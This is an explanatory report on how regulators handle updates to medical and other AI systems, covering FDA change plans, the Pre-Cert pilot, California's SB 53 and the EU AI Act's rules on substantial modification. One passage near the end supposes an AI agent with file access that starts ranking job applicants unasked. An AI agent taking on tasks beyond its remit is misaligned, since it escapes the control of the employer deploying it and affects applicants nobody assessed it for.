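The EU's Medical Device Regulation does not yet provide for plans like these. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation designated by an EU state, called a notified body, checks whether the product meets the rules. An update may count as a significant change and require a new conformity assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell devices with static models.

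The European guidance on significant changes, MDCG 2020-3, applies only to devices certified under the EU's previous rules. These devices may stay on sale for a transitional period, provided that their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. A manufacturer that retrains such a device may therefore lose the transitional period and need a full assessment under the new regulation. For devices already certified under that regulation, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that notified bodies and the manufacturers' own quality systems handle most changes. This is flexible, but two notified bodies could treat the same retraining differently.

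In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would introduce predetermined change control plans for medical devices. The proposal was still going through the legislature in late August 2026. The EU's AI Act already allows for changes that a provider has determined in advance, but it does not settle how much detail the provider has to give.

Japan introduced a similar scheme, IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), in September 2020. A manufacturer asks the authorities to confirm a plan of changes. When it later makes one of those changes, it notifies them instead of applying for another approval. Section 515C does not require routine notices, although it lets the FDA demand one when a device does not work as intended. Routine notices would be easy to add to the American scheme, and the FDA could use them to see which version was in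 use at the time of an accident and which companies were updating most often.

### Changes that nobody can list in advance

Freyer and colleagues, who include an employee of the device maker Philips, welcome the European proposal but see an unresolved conflict. Makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes when they apply, so a plan would not cover those changes. They think American experience shows that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

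The plan can cover only changes that a company can describe in advance, but it works because of this limitation. The FDA can agree to pass marks for a retrained brain-bleed classifier because both sides know what the next version is supposed to do. If a company can't describe a change, it can't say how it will test that change, and the regulator would be approving little more than the company's good intentions.

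The criticism is stronger for systems with many uses. A classifier that answers one question can be held to a minimum sensitivity, but an assistant that summarises records, suggests diagnoses and answers questions about drugs would need hundreds of separate tests, and a new underlying model could change its performance on all of them at once. Freyer and colleagues also mention systems that search PubMed, a database of medical research that grows every day. Their answers can change without any update from the manufacturer, so a list of planned modifications would not include the cause. In its January 2025 webinar, the FDA said its guidance applies to generative AI but contains no specific recommendations for it.

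The difficulty of foreseeing changes does not fully explain why there are so few plans, though. Retraining an image classifier on more scans of the same kind is among the most predictable changes in software development, yet the 2024 sample contains only 15 plans for radiology, more than for any other specialty.

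## Certifying the developer instead of the product

An authorised change plan helps only with updates that a company can describe in advance. The FDA also tested an approach that doesn't require this description in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which ran from July 2017 to September 2022. Under this approach, the agency would examine the company, then let it release and update lower-risk software largely on its own judgement. The FDA gave up on the idea under existing law after the pilot, but similar ideas have since appeared in proposals for regulating the companies that build the most capable AI models.

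The FDA tried certifying developers because software changes faster than medical hardware. Hardware makers modify their products every few months to years, while software developers do so every few weeks to months, according to the FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the working model for the pilot.

Nine companies took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs White House approval before it asks ten or more organisations for the same information, so the FDA stopped at nine. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* criticises the selection for favouring large corporations when many innovations come from small and medium-sized firms.

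### The excellence appraisal

A company would first have gone through an "excellence appraisal" lasting two to five days. The FDA wanted to see excellence in five areas:

- product quality
- patient safety
- clinical responsibility, which includes running sound clinical evaluations and labelling products properly
- cybersecurity
- a "proactive culture" of watching for problems and learning from them

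The appraisal team would talk to engineers and clinical staff and look at how the company had applied its procedures to real products. The FDA did not intend this as a compliance audit. Each company would choose which business units to put forward and which performance indicators to track. In one of the FDA's examples, a company counts the bugs that come back after software configuration changes, which is a sensible check on how it handles updates. In another, the two main indicators are how quickly the company gets changes to market and whether users comment positively after a new feature is released. That company also counts critical defects and complaints, but it could do well on both main indicators with an app that gives patients bad advice.

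A company that passed would receive one of two levels of precertification. Level 1 was for organisations with little or no record in medical software, and Level 2 was for those with a proven one. The company's level and the product's risk together determined whether the FDA would review the product before sale. Risk depended on how serious the medical condition was and on whether the software informed a decision, guided treatment, or itself diagnosed or treated the patient.

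Alon, Stern and Torous (2020), in *Assessing the Food and Drug Administration’s Risk-Based Framework for Software Precertification*, classed a meditation app that claims to relieve anxiety as treating a non-serious condition. A Level 1 company would need a "streamlined" review to sell such an app, and a Level 2 company would need no review. Software that diagnoses or treats critical conditions would always need a streamlined review at launch and for major changes, but not for minor ones.

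In a streamlined review, the FDA would skip documents about how the company develops software, because the appraisal had already covered that. Reviewers would focus on the product's clinical results, hazards, cybersecurity and labelling.

Updating a product would not reopen a company's precertification, but the FDA listed mergers, major restructuring, a move into a new area of medicine and recurring safety problems as possible reasons for another appraisal. These concerns were realistic, as Google completed its purchase of Fitbit in 2021, while the pilot was still running, and Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

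### Monitoring in place of review

Precertified companies would have had to collect data on how their products performed in use and share analyses with the FDA. The data would have covered patients' health, users' experience, and the software's accuracy, reliability and security. The FDA planned to look mainly at trends and summaries rather than raw data, and did not intend to publish each company's performance indicators.

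One of its examples is software that marks suspected disease on medical images. The company counts a false positive whenever the software marks something and the radiologist disagrees. When the false-positive rate rises, the company investigates, finds a defect and issues an update, with FDA authorisation if the change requires it. The FDA sees the rate improve and takes this as a sign that the company still deserves its status.

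That works for false alarms, but the same figures would not show tumours that both the software and the radiologist missed. Finding those takes months or years of follow-up, and a company that updates its software every few weeks may have replaced the version in question several times by then. In a 2020 progress report, the FDA acknowledged that it needed more testing to understand how health benefits might show up in such data.

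### Objections from senators and researchers

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA in October 2018 and again about a year later. MedTech Dive reports that they doubted whether excellence appraisals could keep the public safe and whether monitoring after sale would be effective. They also questioned the FDA's use of De Novo classification, the route for new kinds of device, as the legal basis for the pilot.

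In June 2019, the FDA replied to the senators' first letter that precertification was critical to smart oversight of new digital technologies. It maintained that it had the authority to run the pilot, though it might need authority from Congress for a full programme. Under its working model, products from precertified companies would have to meet the same legal standards as any others. This addressed the fear that the standard would drop, but the senators were also asking how the FDA would know whether a product met it.

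Lee and Kesselheim (2018), in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Precertification Pilot Program for Digital Health Software*, worried that a company that can sell a product before studying it has less reason to study it, and that the FDA has less power to enforce deadlines for data once the product is in wide use. Doctors and patients might also assume that somebody had tested the product rigorously. Lee and Kesselheim accepted that the agency could not review every app through constant revisions. According to Healio's *Experts express concerns about FDA precertification program for health apps* (2018), they wanted an adequate study at some point in the life of any software that claims to diagnose or treat disease, however good the company's internal processes. This modest requirement would still allow frequent updates.

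Alon and colleagues applied the risk categories to 120 popular health apps. They judged that 58 would be exempt from review and 62 would need it, at least if they came from a Level 1 company. They could not find a standard measure that separated the two groups. The exempt apps were more likely to collect health information (24 of 58, against 9 of 62), which raises privacy concerns. But only 8 of the exempt apps offered an intervention, compared with 35 of the others, so the categories did pick out many of the apps that try to change a patient's condition. The study did not measure whether the exempt apps were safe.

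### The final report

During the pilot, the FDA applied both the proposed process and its ordinary review to test cases. The ordinary review always decided whether a product could be sold, so no product reached the market on the basis of an appraisal alone.

The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains why the tests produced so little. Few devices were available because only nine companies could take part and only products suited to De Novo classification qualified. Each De Novo decision also creates rules for later devices of the same kind, so conditions written for a precertified company would have bound competitors outside the pilot. The FDA couldn't require extra information from participants, who volunteered a good deal but in forms that were hard to compare.

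The FDA set no fixed criteria for the early appraisals because it didn't want to constrain them too soon. The results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. Reviewers found they could work with a bare statement that the company was precertified, or with a full report, but a summary often raised questions it didn't answer.

The FDA learned more about software companies by tracking measures of their performance over time than by reading their written procedures. It collected 250 indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects and rollbacks (withdrawing a release and restoring the previous version).

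The FDA also concluded that the appraisals could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. This undercuts the original working model, which would have let Level 2 companies sell some of these devices without review. Even for low-risk devices, the FDA needed further work to identify those for which an appraisal would be enough. It still thought that a thorough appraisal could shorten the review of individual products by removing questions about the development process.

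The agency decided that the scheme was not practical under current law and that a new approach would need legislation. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the legal authority and who felt vindicated. Three months later Congress changed the law on updates, but it authorised change plans for individual devices, not precertification of companies.

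The FDA could not run a full programme because it lacked the authority, but the finding about clinical performance would be just as much of a problem under a new law.

### Rules for AI developers

Medical devices need authorisation, and Pre-Cert would have relaxed that requirement for trusted companies. American law requires no equivalent approval for a new language model, so rules aimed at developers of general-purpose AI would mostly add duties.

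Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that a law on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, whichever models they release. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one.

The usual alternative is to define the regulated model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute cost over $100 million. That month OpenAI introduced o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which spend longer working through a question before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini could beat many leading models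 at mathematics and coding, but that the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

Compute is also becoming harder to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and the law would have to specify which operations count. If models keep learning while in use, counting every operation could eventually put almost any popular model over the threshold.

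A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A regulator could keep raising the threshold, but would then have to decide repeatedly which models are at the frontier. Companies and their budgets change more slowly, and legislators can follow them more easily.

Defining regulated models by their dangerous abilities would avoid counting compute, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Some risks also do not come from a single model. For example, a thief might steal a method for training powerful models, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a company with a capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might be tolerable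 alone, but not if the agent can query the weaker model.

One argument for certifying the developer is that AI developers resemble banks. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. An AI model is more like the bank's product if its developer keeps changing it and runs it on the company's own servers. But bank supervisors can also check concrete figures, such as how much capital a bank has to absorb losses, and no equally accepted figure exists for the safety of an AI developer.

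The argument is persuasive about who should be regulated, but it doesn't remove the need to examine models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties might concern a model's properties. If a law requires a billion-dollar developer to test whether its models can help people develop biological weapons, someone still has to decide whether last month's test covers this month's update.

### Small firms and paperwork

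A spending threshold can miss important developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model. It also warns that thresholds based on a company's overall size could catch large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only spending on advanced AI, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, would mostly avoid catching those firms. It would still miss a small developer with a powerful model, so a law would need an additional test for that case.

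A well-organised developer can also release a bad model. Boeing had long experience and FAA authority to have its own staff check compliance, and it still designed MCAS to rely on one sensor. The safety-management audits that regulators plan for driverless cars could have a similar weakness. An auditor can confirm that engineers held a safety meeting before a release, but the minutes will look much the same whether or not the engineers understood the risk.

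The FDA's experience suggests that inspecting results as well as procedures is a partial remedy. An auditor of an AI developer could ask how many faults users found that internal tests had missed, how long the company took to fix them, and how often it had to withdraw an update. A developer might respond by recording fewer faults, so the auditor would also need access to the original reports.

### California's SB 53

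California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the successor to SB 1047, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It places duties on developers but still identifies them by compute. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million.

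SB 53 requires these large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that New York's RAISE Act sets a single limit of 72 hours. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, which the RAISE Act does not.

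The problem of versions also arises under SB 53. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report, so it both writes the test and applies it. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations needs no report, even if it is more capable than its predecessor.

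The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework. But ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. It also accuses the three leading developers of weakening or working around their own commitments over the past two years. A published framework makes such retreats visible, but a company can lawfully replace a strict promise with a weaker one if it publishes the change and its reasons.

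Three states now require frontier safety frameworks by law, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Congress could replace these state laws with a national system. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two proposals from June 2026, a blueprint from OpenAI and a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. By early December, Congress had not enacted a frontier AI law, and SB 53 remained in force.

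### Does a good process predict a safe product?

Companies can already obtain a certificate for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks that an organisation uses when it develops or deploys AI. As with other management-system standards, certification does not cover the organisation's products, so two certified companies could sell mammography models of very different quality.

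Careful companies probably make safer products on average, because they are more likely to notice faults before release and to fix those found afterwards. During Pre-Cert, the FDA saw companies use their own performance data to improve their procedures and their devices.

But there is little evidence that an appraisal can predict which products will be safe. The FDA listed the link between rigorous processes and safe, effective software among the pilot's "fundamental premises", but did not test it by comparing how often products from highly rated and poorly rated companies failed. The participants were volunteers, and the FDA aimed the pilot at organisations with a strong culture of quality, so there was no group of badly run companies for comparison.

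Nine companies would have been too few in any case. Suppose that 10% of devices from ordinary companies develop a serious fault, compared with 5% from companies that do well in an appraisal. That would halve the failure rate, but a study would need more than 400 devices from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Even then, the result would apply only to averages, and a hospital choosing a particular device, or deciding whether to install its latest update, could still end up with a serious fault.

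## When the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells AI for a high-risk use must run a quality management system covering its procedures. Before sale, it must also show through a conformity assessment that the particular AI system complies with the Act. That assessment remains valid until somebody makes what the Act calls a substantial modification. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment.

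An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to check the product, as with many medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while a spam filter normally isn't.

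### Who checks the system

The Act places most duties on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The technical documentation records how the provider designed and tested the system. The quality management system covers the provider's procedures for design, testing, data and later changes.

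Providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics assess themselves, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. They check their quality management system and compare their documentation with the requirements, so no outsider has to see the documentation before sale. The Commission can later require outside assessment for these systems.

A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request) or the Commission's own common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must examine both the quality management system and the technical documentation. For medical devices and other Annex I products, the AI requirements are checked as part of the product's usual assessment.

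The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. After sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. If monitoring reveals a fault, the provider must correct it, and the correction may be a substantial modification.

When a notified body has certified a biometric system, the provider must tell that body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Providers that assess their own systems decide alone whether a change needs a new assessment, although national market surveillance authorities can challenge the decision afterwards.

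### High-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028

None of these duties is compulsory yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act that delays the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In general, a high-risk system already on sale by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

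The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) give as reasons for the amendments that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the bodies that will supervise and assess AI systems. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards or other support tools were available, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

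Because of the delay, there are no enforcement decisions on which updates count as substantial. For now, providers have only the wording of the Act, the practice under older product laws and hypothetical examples to guide them.

### The definition of a substantial modification

Article 3(23) concerns changes made after a system goes on sale or into use. Such a change is substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

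The word "affected" is ambiguous. Accuracy is one of the requirements, so retraining that makes a model more accurate arguably affects compliance. A provider could reply that the update does not affect compliance if the system met its accuracy target before and still meets it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page supports a broad reading. It refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles. Applied literally, this one could require a provider to reassess a system after moving it to another operating system, even if every output stayed the same.

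The intended purpose is easier to determine because the provider defines it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* defines it to include the specific context and conditions of use described in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider could therefore change the intended purpose without changing the software or the hash of its parameter file, for instance by advertising a tool for hiring shop assistants as suitable for choosing managers.

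### How older product rules treat updates

The AI Act borrowed the idea of substantial modification from EU product law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) compares the two. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and other CERRE members gave support or input to the series, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the content.

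The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, sets two conditions for treating a modified product as new when it is then supplied or put into service. Its performance, purpose or type must have changed in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and the hazard must be different or the risk higher. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. The AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" does not require a higher risk, so as worded it covers improvements that the Blue Guide's test would exclude.

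The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, defines substantial modification much as the AI Act does. In draft guidance, the European Commission suggested asking whether an update opens new routes for attackers, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The final guidance, issued on 27 July 2026, contains 67 practical examples on substantial modification and other subjects, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

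Schnurr thinks the AI Act's guidelines could borrow this method, though not the thresholds. Asking whether an update creates new risks is sensible, because providers would otherwise have a reason to leave known faults unfixed. But the question is harder to answer for a retrained model than for most security patches, because the provider has to test the model first.

Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer doing a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unchanged. After retraining, a provider could probably keep its evidence about the user interface, but it would have to repeat most of its accuracy tests.

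### Systems that continue to learn

For high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after sale, Article 43(4) does not count changes to the system and its performance as substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes.

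It is unclear whether this exemption covers scheduled retraining. Suppose a provider retrains its model every January, tests the result and releases it as a new version. The system continues to learn over several years, but Recital 128 describes learning systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and a model that stays locked between releases doesn't adapt automatically. On this reading, the exemption applies only to continual learning.

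The provider may not need the exemption, though, because Article 3(23) already excludes from "substantial modification" any change foreseen or planned in the first assessment. If that assessment covered the yearly retraining, the new version should not count as one, whether or not the system "continues to learn". Schnurr also treats anticipated changes and the exemption for learning systems as separate grounds for avoiding a new assessment.

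It is harder to say how much the provider has to foresee. A provider that writes "We will retrain the model every year on recent applications" has foreseen the retraining but has said almost nothing about the model that will result. If that were enough, the provider could release a very different model each year without a new assessment, while a provider of a continually learning system would have to describe its changes in detail. There is no obvious reason in the Act to treat retraining more leniently.

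Requiring a proper plan in both cases makes more sense. The plan would set out the data, tests and pass marks for each update, much like the change plans that the FDA authorises for medical devices. An assessment can't support a claim that future versions will comply unless it covers how the provider will test them. A cautious provider can write such a plan now and satisfy either reading. The main difference from the American scheme is that most Annex III providers would approve their own plans.

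Article 15 uses the same phrase, "continue to learn", for systems whose providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act calls these feedback loops. For example, a recruitment model might give low scores to people with gaps in their careers, so recruiters interview and hire few of them. If the provider then trains the next version on who was hired, the new model will probably score them low too. One remedy is to have recruiters judge a random sample of applicants without seeing their scores, and include those results in the training data.

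This feedback loop can develop whether the model updates itself every night or the provider retrains it every January. A provider that claims the exemption for scheduled retraining should therefore also accept the duty on feedback loops. Even if neither the exemption nor the duty applies to scheduled retraining, the Act's data requirements oblige the provider to look for bias in its training data and correct it.

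### Updating a recruitment system

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys software its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later also uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, data of a kind the vendor never used to train or validate the model. The department also adds a feature that analyses video recordings from candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes are probably a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them.

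He then describes smaller changes, and leaves open whether they would count.

The retailer might use the unchanged software to rank external applicants for every job it advertises. This would still be recruitment, the same use listed in Annex III, and Schnurr finds the Act ambiguous about expansion within one listed use. But the vendor assessed the system for entry-level retail roles, and the intended purpose includes the specific context of use. The software's ability to rank shop assistants is weak evidence that it can rank accountants, so there is a strong case for a new assessment.

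The retailer's HR department might periodically retrain the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The data would be of the same kind, but the model's relative accuracy across demographic groups could change. The vendor's first conformity assessment may well have covered this change if the vendor supplied a retraining tool that blocks any new model whose results fall outside set limits. It almost certainly did not cover the change if the retailer hired a contractor to retrain the model without the vendor's knowledge.

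A single retailer may have too few applicants for even a good tool to detect a problem. Suppose 40 people over 60 apply in a year and the system shortlists 8 of them, or 20%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10.5% to 35%, so a fall in the true rate from 20% to 15% could easily go unnoticed.

**New scoring weights.** The retailer might use the vendor's settings page to change how much each skill counts and lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor presumably expected customers to use these settings, but they can alter the results considerably. Suppose 300 women and 300 men apply, and a cut-off of 80 points puts 60 of each on the shortlist. Lowering the cut-off to 70 might put 90 women and 120 men on it, raising the selection rate from 20% for both groups to 30% for women and 40% for men. The vendor could test a range of settings before sale and prevent customers from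 choosing settings outside it.

**A new underlying model.** Finally, the vendor might replace the product's general-purpose model with a newer one that makes the predictions significantly more or less accurate. Among the smaller changes, this one has the strongest case for a new assessment, because the vendor may have foreseen the replacement but could not have tested a model that did not yet exist. A plan written in advance could still cover the replacement if it required the vendor to run a demanding set of tests on each new model before release.

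It can also be unclear when a modification takes effect. Software companies often test an update by giving some users the new version and comparing the results with the old one. The Act exempts much research and testing before sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. If the recruitment vendor tried a new model on 5% of real applicants, an authority might regard this as deployment of a modified system. The Act allows real-world tests of high-risk systems with a testing plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved. Such tests would take longer to arrange than an ordinary software trial, but applicants have a legitimate interest in knowing that an experimental model may reject them.

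### A permitted update that disrupts other systems

Schnurr's hospital example involves four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation. System B suggests anaesthetic doses, which are more cautious for patients whom A rates as high-risk. After the operation, System C monitors the patient for signs of deterioration. It alerts nurses sooner for patients whom A rated as high-risk, and later for low-risk patients so that nurses get fewer false alarms. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

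The vendor of System A recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The first assessment included a plan that covers this update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the risk ratings that B and C receive may now mean something different from the ones their vendors used for validation, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

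Suppose System C gives an alert at a heart rate of 110 for high-risk patients and 130 for low-risk ones. The old version of A rated most 80-year-olds as high-risk, and the new version correctly moves the healthier ones into the low-risk group. C's vendor had tested the limit of 130 on low-risk patients who were mostly younger. If the heart rate of one of these healthier 80-year-olds rises to 120, C no longer gives an alert, even though her risk rating is now more accurate.

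The example is hypothetical, but the image-processing upgrade that made an unchanged mammography AI recall far more cases had a similar effect.

Each of the four systems could still have a valid assessment. One possible solution is to treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk classification do this. An update to A would then also change the combined system, and the hospital that connected the parts might be responsible for it. But the draft deals with classification, so it does not settle whether the combination needs its own assessment or who would carry it out.

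The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of any AI built into that system, but it does not provide a general procedure for vendors to warn one another about updates. A hospital could require such warnings in its purchasing contracts. It could also run stored patient records through all four systems before installing an update to any of them.

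### Customers who become providers

Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, as long as the system remains high-risk. If the retailer's changes are a substantial modification, the retailer therefore takes over responsibility from the vendor and has to carry out the new conformity assessment and meet the provider's other duties. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system also becomes its provider, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.

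A retailer is poorly placed to do this work because it may know little about the original training data or tests. Article 25 therefore requires the vendor, as the original provider, to supply information, reasonable technical access and other help. But the retailer does not appear to have a direct duty to tell the vendor that it has modified the system, so the vendor may first learn of the change when the retailer asks for the documents.

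A company can also become a provider by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company connects a general-purpose chatbot to its own software, sends it a job description and CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even though it has not altered the chatbot. The Commission applies a separate test, based partly on computing power, to companies that modify a general-purpose model itself.

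The position is less clear if the company gives all its employees a general assistant and some people in HR use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees. Nobody has decided to deploy a recruitment system, but the assistant may influence who gets an interview. If even light use of this kind counted as high-risk, a great many employers would become providers of high-risk AI, but a high threshold would let companies do much of their screening with a tool that nobody has assessed for that purpose.

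AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with less supervision, make this even harder. An agent with access to a company's files might start ranking applicants as one step in a larger task, without being asked. Article 25 is written for cases where somebody modifies the intended purpose, and Schnurr considers it poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

If the original provider has clearly forbidden turning its system into a high-risk one, it doesn't have to help a customer who does so anyway. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells a chatbot platform, excludes high-risk uses in its policy and limits them by technical means. Endal and colleagues, who work in legal compliance, find the definition of substantial modification vague. Misreading it could lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3%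 of global annual revenue for breaking the rules for high-risk systems.

### Writing a broad first assessment

Foreseen changes do not count as substantial, so a provider benefits from foreseeing as many as possible. Schnurr calls the decision about which changes to cover a strategic choice, because it determines how the work of reassessment is divided between the provider and its customers. A recruitment vendor that assesses its product only for shop assistants can start selling sooner. If it also covers office jobs, yearly retraining and a range of scoring weights, it has more to test at the start, but its customers can make those changes without becoming providers.

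Listing more changes in the first assessment is desirable if the vendor also tests for them, but it may list them without doing the testing. For most Annex III systems, the company that benefits from a long list also decides whether the evidence supports it, and an outsider may not read the file until something goes wrong. Authorities could discourage untested lists by treating a change as foreseen only if the first assessment contains a test for it.

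Schnurr wants the definition of a substantial modification to generally exclude routine updates, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. This would suit the companies that supported CERRE's series, but the concern is reasonable. He also recognises that many small updates could add up to a substantial change without any of them requiring a new assessment. He suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on their cumulative effect, though he notes that this would create more work for providers.

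### Guidelines and standards

The European Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification but has no deadline for them, according to its *Article 96* page. By contrast, the Digital Omnibus set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for new guidelines on how the Act fits with other product laws. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) listed guidelines on substantial modification among those in preparation. In January 2026 the Commission said it would develop its guidance during the year, but it does not appear to have published any on this subject by early December.

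Schnurr wants the guidelines to list changes that do and do not count, and to give general criteria, such as new functions that create risks or a significant change in accuracy or bias. He also wants them to cover changes outside the model, including changes to prompts, filters and human oversight. For example, if the retailer's recruiters stopped reading the applications that the system had rejected, the software would be the same, but its mistakes would be more likely to deny somebody an interview.

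Most of the technical standards are late too. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one in August. They published a standard on quality management systems in October 2026, but the others were still in development.

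Once a harmonised standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The October standard covers the provider's organisation. Without standards for accuracy and robustness, a recruitment vendor has to decide for itself how accurate its system must be, and then whether an update has affected its compliance. Makers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body if the missing standards are not ready by December 2027 and the Commission has not issued common specifications instead.

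## When a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one

The provider of a high-risk system can compare each change with the purpose it stated at the first assessment, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no such baseline. Customers may use one model to translate contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and the developer never hears about most of the products they build. EU regulators therefore look mainly at who changed the model and how much computing power the change took.

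Modifying a general-purpose model can determine which company has to meet the AI Act's duties. It can't reopen an approval, because nobody approves these models before they go on sale in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

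These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Counting operations

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission could not write a precise list of those tasks, so it uses training compute instead. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

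By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is typical for models of that size trained on a large amount of data.

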